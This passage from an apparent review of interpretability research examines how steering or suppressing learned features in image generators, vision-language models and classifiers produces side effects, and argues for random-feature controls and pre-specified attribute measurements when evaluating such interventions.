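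Finally, researchers often set features to values far outside their normal range. Bender and colleagues found that changing a feature by a small fixed amount barely changed a face, while large changes produced unrealistic images. They instead move each feature to the lowest or highest value it takes in a set of real images. This keeps each feature within its normal range, but the resulting combination of features may still not occur in any photograph.

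### How much of the effect reaches the target

To measure side effects, researchers can list several attributes in advance, put them on a common scale and record how much each one changes. These invented edits all change the target visibly:

| Edit | Change in target | Change in second attribute | Change in third attribute | Share of effect on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40% |
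| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Selective | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 86% |

The mixed edit could look as successful as the selective one in a before-and-after picture, even though it is only slightly more focused than an edit that changes everything equally.

A direction named after the attribute it changes most can still be less focused than a typical random direction. With three attributes, the largest effect always makes up at least a third of the total. If a random direction's effects are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, we calculate that the largest averages about 57% of the total. Researchers therefore have to name random control directions in the same way as the features they compare them with.

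*Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (Shabrina, Putri and colleagues, 2025) examines the side effects of using an existing method to add a fringe to men's faces. In the training data, fringes appear mostly on women. The image generator, StyleGAN2, takes 18 layers of numbers as input. The first four mainly control pose, face shape and gender, the next four control hairstyle, and the last ten control colour, skin and makeup. The edit changed the hair layers as intended, but also changed the gender and makeup layers by 0.13 to 0.16. In the example pictures, it also added makeup and altered the man's identity.

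Shabrina and colleagues then blocked all changes outside the four hair layers. The measured side effects fell to almost zero, which they describe as near-perfect disentanglement. But the measure records changes in the blocked layers, so it had to fall. Blocking 14 of 18 layers also makes the whole edit smaller. If the original edit was spread evenly across the layers, its average size would drop from 0.152 to about 0.034, and the reported value is 0.041. The pictures look better, but a fair test would compare edits that add equally visible fringes and measure gender and makeup in the pictures.

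### Removing one concept and keeping the rest

The study with the pencil poem also scored side effects. For 100 SAE features, the researchers tried to insert each feature's concept into LLaVA's answers to ten requests, such as inventing a holiday, and to remove it from image descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results. The researchers compared SAE steering with difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between two groups' average activations.

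| Test | Result | SAE features | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion | Request still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion | Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Removal | Concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Removal | Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Removal | Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The two methods removed the target about equally often, so a test that measured only the removal of the target would have missed a large difference in side effects. The insertion results are harder to compare because difference-in-means inserted the concept more often but disrupted the answers more. A weaker difference-in-means edit might have matched the SAE.

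*DUNE* deals with this problem by varying the strength of the edit. Its test removes a concept, such as a cake, from a caption written by LLaVA-OneVision. The researchers first ask the model whether the image shows a cake and calculate how much each of DUNE's subunits contributes to the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". They then set the top contributors to a negative multiple of their highest activation. Two measures describe the new caption:

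- Target removal is the share of captions that no longer mention the concept or a close synonym, as judged by a language model.
- Non-target retention is the share of other COCO objects named in the original caption that the new caption still names.

The combined score is the rate at which an edit removes the target, multiplied by the share of other objects it keeps. An edit that removes the target 80% of the time and keeps 70% of the other objects scores 56 out of 100. An edit that erases the whole caption scores 0, and so does one that changes nothing.

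At several removal rates, steering DUNE's subunits kept more of the other objects than steering the original neurons or the features of four SAEs. This is better evidence than a single edited caption, but the retention measure is crude. It matches whole words, so replacing "dog" with "puppy" counts as a loss. It also ignores colours, actions and any objects the edit wrongly adds.

The result also doesn't show that the network treats the subunits as separate concepts, because later layers receive only their sum. Turning down a subunit has exactly the same effect as lowering the original neuron by some amount. Subunits can improve steering only by showing which neurons to lower, and by how much in each part of each image.

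### Steering scores that ignore side effects

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for CLIP on both interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, an automatic tool chose a label for each feature and scored how well the label fitted. For steerability, the researchers gave LLaVA a white image, set the feature to a high value and asked what the image showed, in one word. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the label. Steering the "dishwasher" feature produced "dishwasher", but steering the "rubble" feature produced "shadow".

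| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that only 19% of the features scored high on both. However, "high" means above the SAE's own average, so many features would count as low even in an excellent SAE. The more informative comparison is with the 17% that would score high on both if the two scores were unrelated. Because the two figures are so close, knowing that a feature has a fitting label barely helps predict whether it can steer the output towards that label.

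The steerability score can't detect most side effects, because a one-word answer is too short to show them and a white image has no other content to disturb. In a similar check in the study with the pencil poem, steering raised the similarity between the one-word answer and the feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so the increase is about half the gap between them. This is a clear effect on the target, but the test does not measure any other effect.

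Kulkarni and colleagues tried to improve the SAE by removing the 35,536 features with the lowest combined scores and training new features for concepts that a user specifies. In one of the steering tests, the average score rose from 0.198 for the original SAE to 0.261 for the new version, called CB-SAE. The features they kept already averaged 0.263, and the new ones averaged 0.231. The average therefore rose because they discarded low-scoring features, which did not make any remaining feature steer better. The new features have better-fitting labels and let users steer concepts that the original SAE lacked.

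Classification tasks can reveal side effects of an edit. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) introduced measures of how precisely features steer CLIP's output, then suppressed selected features on three tasks. One uses typographic attacks, in which writing on an object, such as the word "pizza" on an apple, misleads the model. Another uses Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background usually but not always matches the type of bird. The third uses faces from CelebA. Suppressing the features for the writing or the background helps only if the information about the apple or the bird survives. Performance improved on all three tasks, and the middle layers gave the best disentanglement. The edits therefore preserved what each task needed, but they could still have changed things that the tasks do not measure.

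### Checking that the intended feature moved

Bender and colleagues built a check into their method, DiDAE. The method takes an image's vector from a network such as CLIP, moves it along one direction from a dictionary, and uses an image generator to turn the result back into a picture. To find which directions a classifier relies on, DiDAE counts "verified flips". A flip is verified if the classifier gives a different answer for the new picture, and if encoding that picture shows that the intended coefficient rose or fell as intended.

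They tested this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. They had selected its training images so that it would learn to rely on water jets. They used an existing SAE with 6,144 directions. The names come from CLIP-Dissect, a separate tool that labels directions automatically:

| Direction | Flips predicted from the edited vector | Verified flips |
|---|---|---|
| Water jet | 444 | 92 |
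| "Hertfordshire" | 309 | 4 |

"Hertfordshire" would have ranked second based on the predictions alone. For the water jet, 109 new pictures changed the classifier's answer, and 92 of these (84%) passed the check on the coefficient. A coefficient that moved up or down at random would pass half the time.

Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the check confirms only that the intended coefficient changed, and it does not measure the other 6,143 coefficients. On a task with railway cars, many edits along the "tracks" direction passed the check even though they changed the whole scene. Some turned a photograph of a car into an empty track, which the classifier labelled a freight car. The edits were more selective on artificial images of several three-digit numbers, where switching off one SAE feature removed the matching number and left its neighbours intact.

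The researchers labelled the water-jet direction and two others as irrelevant to the class, then retrained the classifier on pictures edited along these directions, keeping the original labels. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. The larger gain was on the images where relying on the jet should have caused errors. The edits must have left enough of the boats intact for the classifier to learn something useful from them, but the result doesn't show that each edit changed only one thing.

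This test can also expose edits that change the prediction without meaningfully changing the picture. On CelebA, an older method, SCE, scored 96.5% on a measure of successful flips, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE, but many of SCE's edits covered the faces with masks and textures. Retraining on DiDAE's pictures removed 35.5% of the classifier's errors, compared with 23.4% for SCE's.

### Correcting a deepfake detector

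Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, report that they corrected 99.8% of the errors of a detector that classifies face images as real or deepfake by editing its concepts. They found 16 concept directions in one of the detector's late layers and named most of them after parts of the face, such as "fake-mouth" and "real-eyes". For each misclassified image, they weakened concepts that supported the wrong answer and strengthened concepts that supported the right one.

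The detector has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Moving along random directions might do this too, if the researchers chose which way to move along each. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 2, and moving by 1 along the most effective direction changes the lead by 5. The layer's activations vary mainly in about 25 dimensions, so a random direction within these dimensions typically has a fifth of that effect. Moving by 1 along each of five random directions, always in the way that helps, would reduce the lead by about 4 on average. This would correct most of the errors, even though random directions don't represent concepts.

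Vanian and colleagues don't report such a control, but one of their directions is close to one. It was active in 0.0% of the images and they could not name it, yet its sensitivity score for "real" was 0.98, nearly the highest of the 16. A direction can therefore strongly affect the answer without representing anything that appears in the images. They also chose which concepts to edit by their sensitivity scores, so the answer was already likely to change.

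In a second test, they replaced all of one image's concept strengths with another's. The detector then gave the second image's answer in 87% of cases. However, about 78% of the images are fake, so if they paired images at random, about 66% of pairs would share a class, and most pairs would need no change of answer. The result still suggests that the 16 directions together carry much of the information the detector uses, but it doesn't show that any one of them is a separate concept.

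The evidence is better for some of the individual concepts. "Fake-nose" was present in 91% of the test images made by one forgery method, 11% of those made by another and 1% of real images, although the detector's output distinguishes only real from fake. The concepts' names are less certain, because the regions where "fake-mouth" was active overlapped most with the lower lip, but with an IoU of only 0.07.

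### Features that look separate but do not steer separately

A feature that responds to only one concept might seem certain to steer only that concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so the results may not carry over to image networks. Their SAEs had high disentanglement scores for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value of these concepts, such as past tense, they found the most strongly correlated feature and set it to five times its highest activation. They then used simple classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept had changed. Their selectivity score is

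selectivity = |change in target| / total |change in other concepts|

The mixed edit in the table of invented effects would have a selectivity score of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Across three types of SAE, two models and two training sets, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, which means that roughly 20% to 46% of the total effect fell on the target. An equal change in every value would score lower, between 0.11 and 0.14, because the formula counts seven to nine values besides the target. But even the best individual feature scored only 1.29, or 56%, on selectivity and 1.67, or 63%, on the companion measure of whether other features leave a concept unchanged.

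Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the features interfere with one another by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum explained at least 98% of the variation, so the features hardly interacted, yet each still changed several concepts. Both can be true because, by the first-order formula, if effects are approximately linear, the effects of moving along two directions add, even when both directions are random.

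These results may understate what SAEs can do. Each concept was spread over about ten features, and the researchers steered only one. The extreme setting could also have caused side effects that a smaller change would avoid. But the study shows that a high disentanglement score can't replace measuring what else changes.

### Rebuilding an image by hand

People may notice side effects more easily when they have to control the features themselves. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked people to rebuild a target example, such as an image, by adjusting the dimensions of a model's representation.

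Matching a target picture of a disc is harder with an entangled representation. Suppose the target disc is larger than the current one but equally bright. With one slider for size and another for brightness, a person only has to move the size slider. In the rotated description, they have to move both sliders, because moving either one alone also changes the brightness.

On artificial data, performance on this task separated entangled models from disentangled ones much more reliably than the baselines did. On a real data set, it also distinguished methods that researchers had widely believed, but never shown, to differ in interpretability. The task has a correct answer, unlike a latent traversal, and side effects make that answer harder to reach.

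The task suits image generators with a few adjustable dimensions. Nobody could rebuild an image by adjusting 49,152 SAE features, and a small selection of them might leave out features needed to match the target. Success also shows only that people can control the generator, which may not be the network whose concepts the researchers want to explain.

### What a controlled intervention establishes

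Researchers should compare an intervention with a control that uses random features, selected and labeled by the same procedure, and changes the activations by the same distance. For an SAE, these features could come from an untrained SAE. Researchers should also list the attributes to measure before they see the results, and test the intervention on a random sample of images at several strengths within the feature's normal range.

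Suppose a hair feature passes such a test. It changes hair by 0.6 and two other attributes by 0.05 each, while none of 200 control features changes hair by more than 0.2 or has more than 70% of its effect on one attribute. This would show that, for images like those tested, the feature controls hair much more strongly and selectively than an arbitrary feature does. A match with human labels can't show this, because a feature can match the label "hair" without affecting hair.

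The result covers only the attributes the researchers measured, and it depends on the tools they used to measure them. A makeup classifier trained on CelebA may also respond to hair, which would make an edit appear to have side effects it doesn't have, or hide real ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by having people rate some of the pictures without knowing which edit produced them.

Being able to control an attribute also doesn't explain how the network normally produces it. A direction may change the hair in an image when researchers adjust it, even if its activation hardly varies across ordinary images. Researchers still need a deletion test with a random control to check whether the network relies on the direction.
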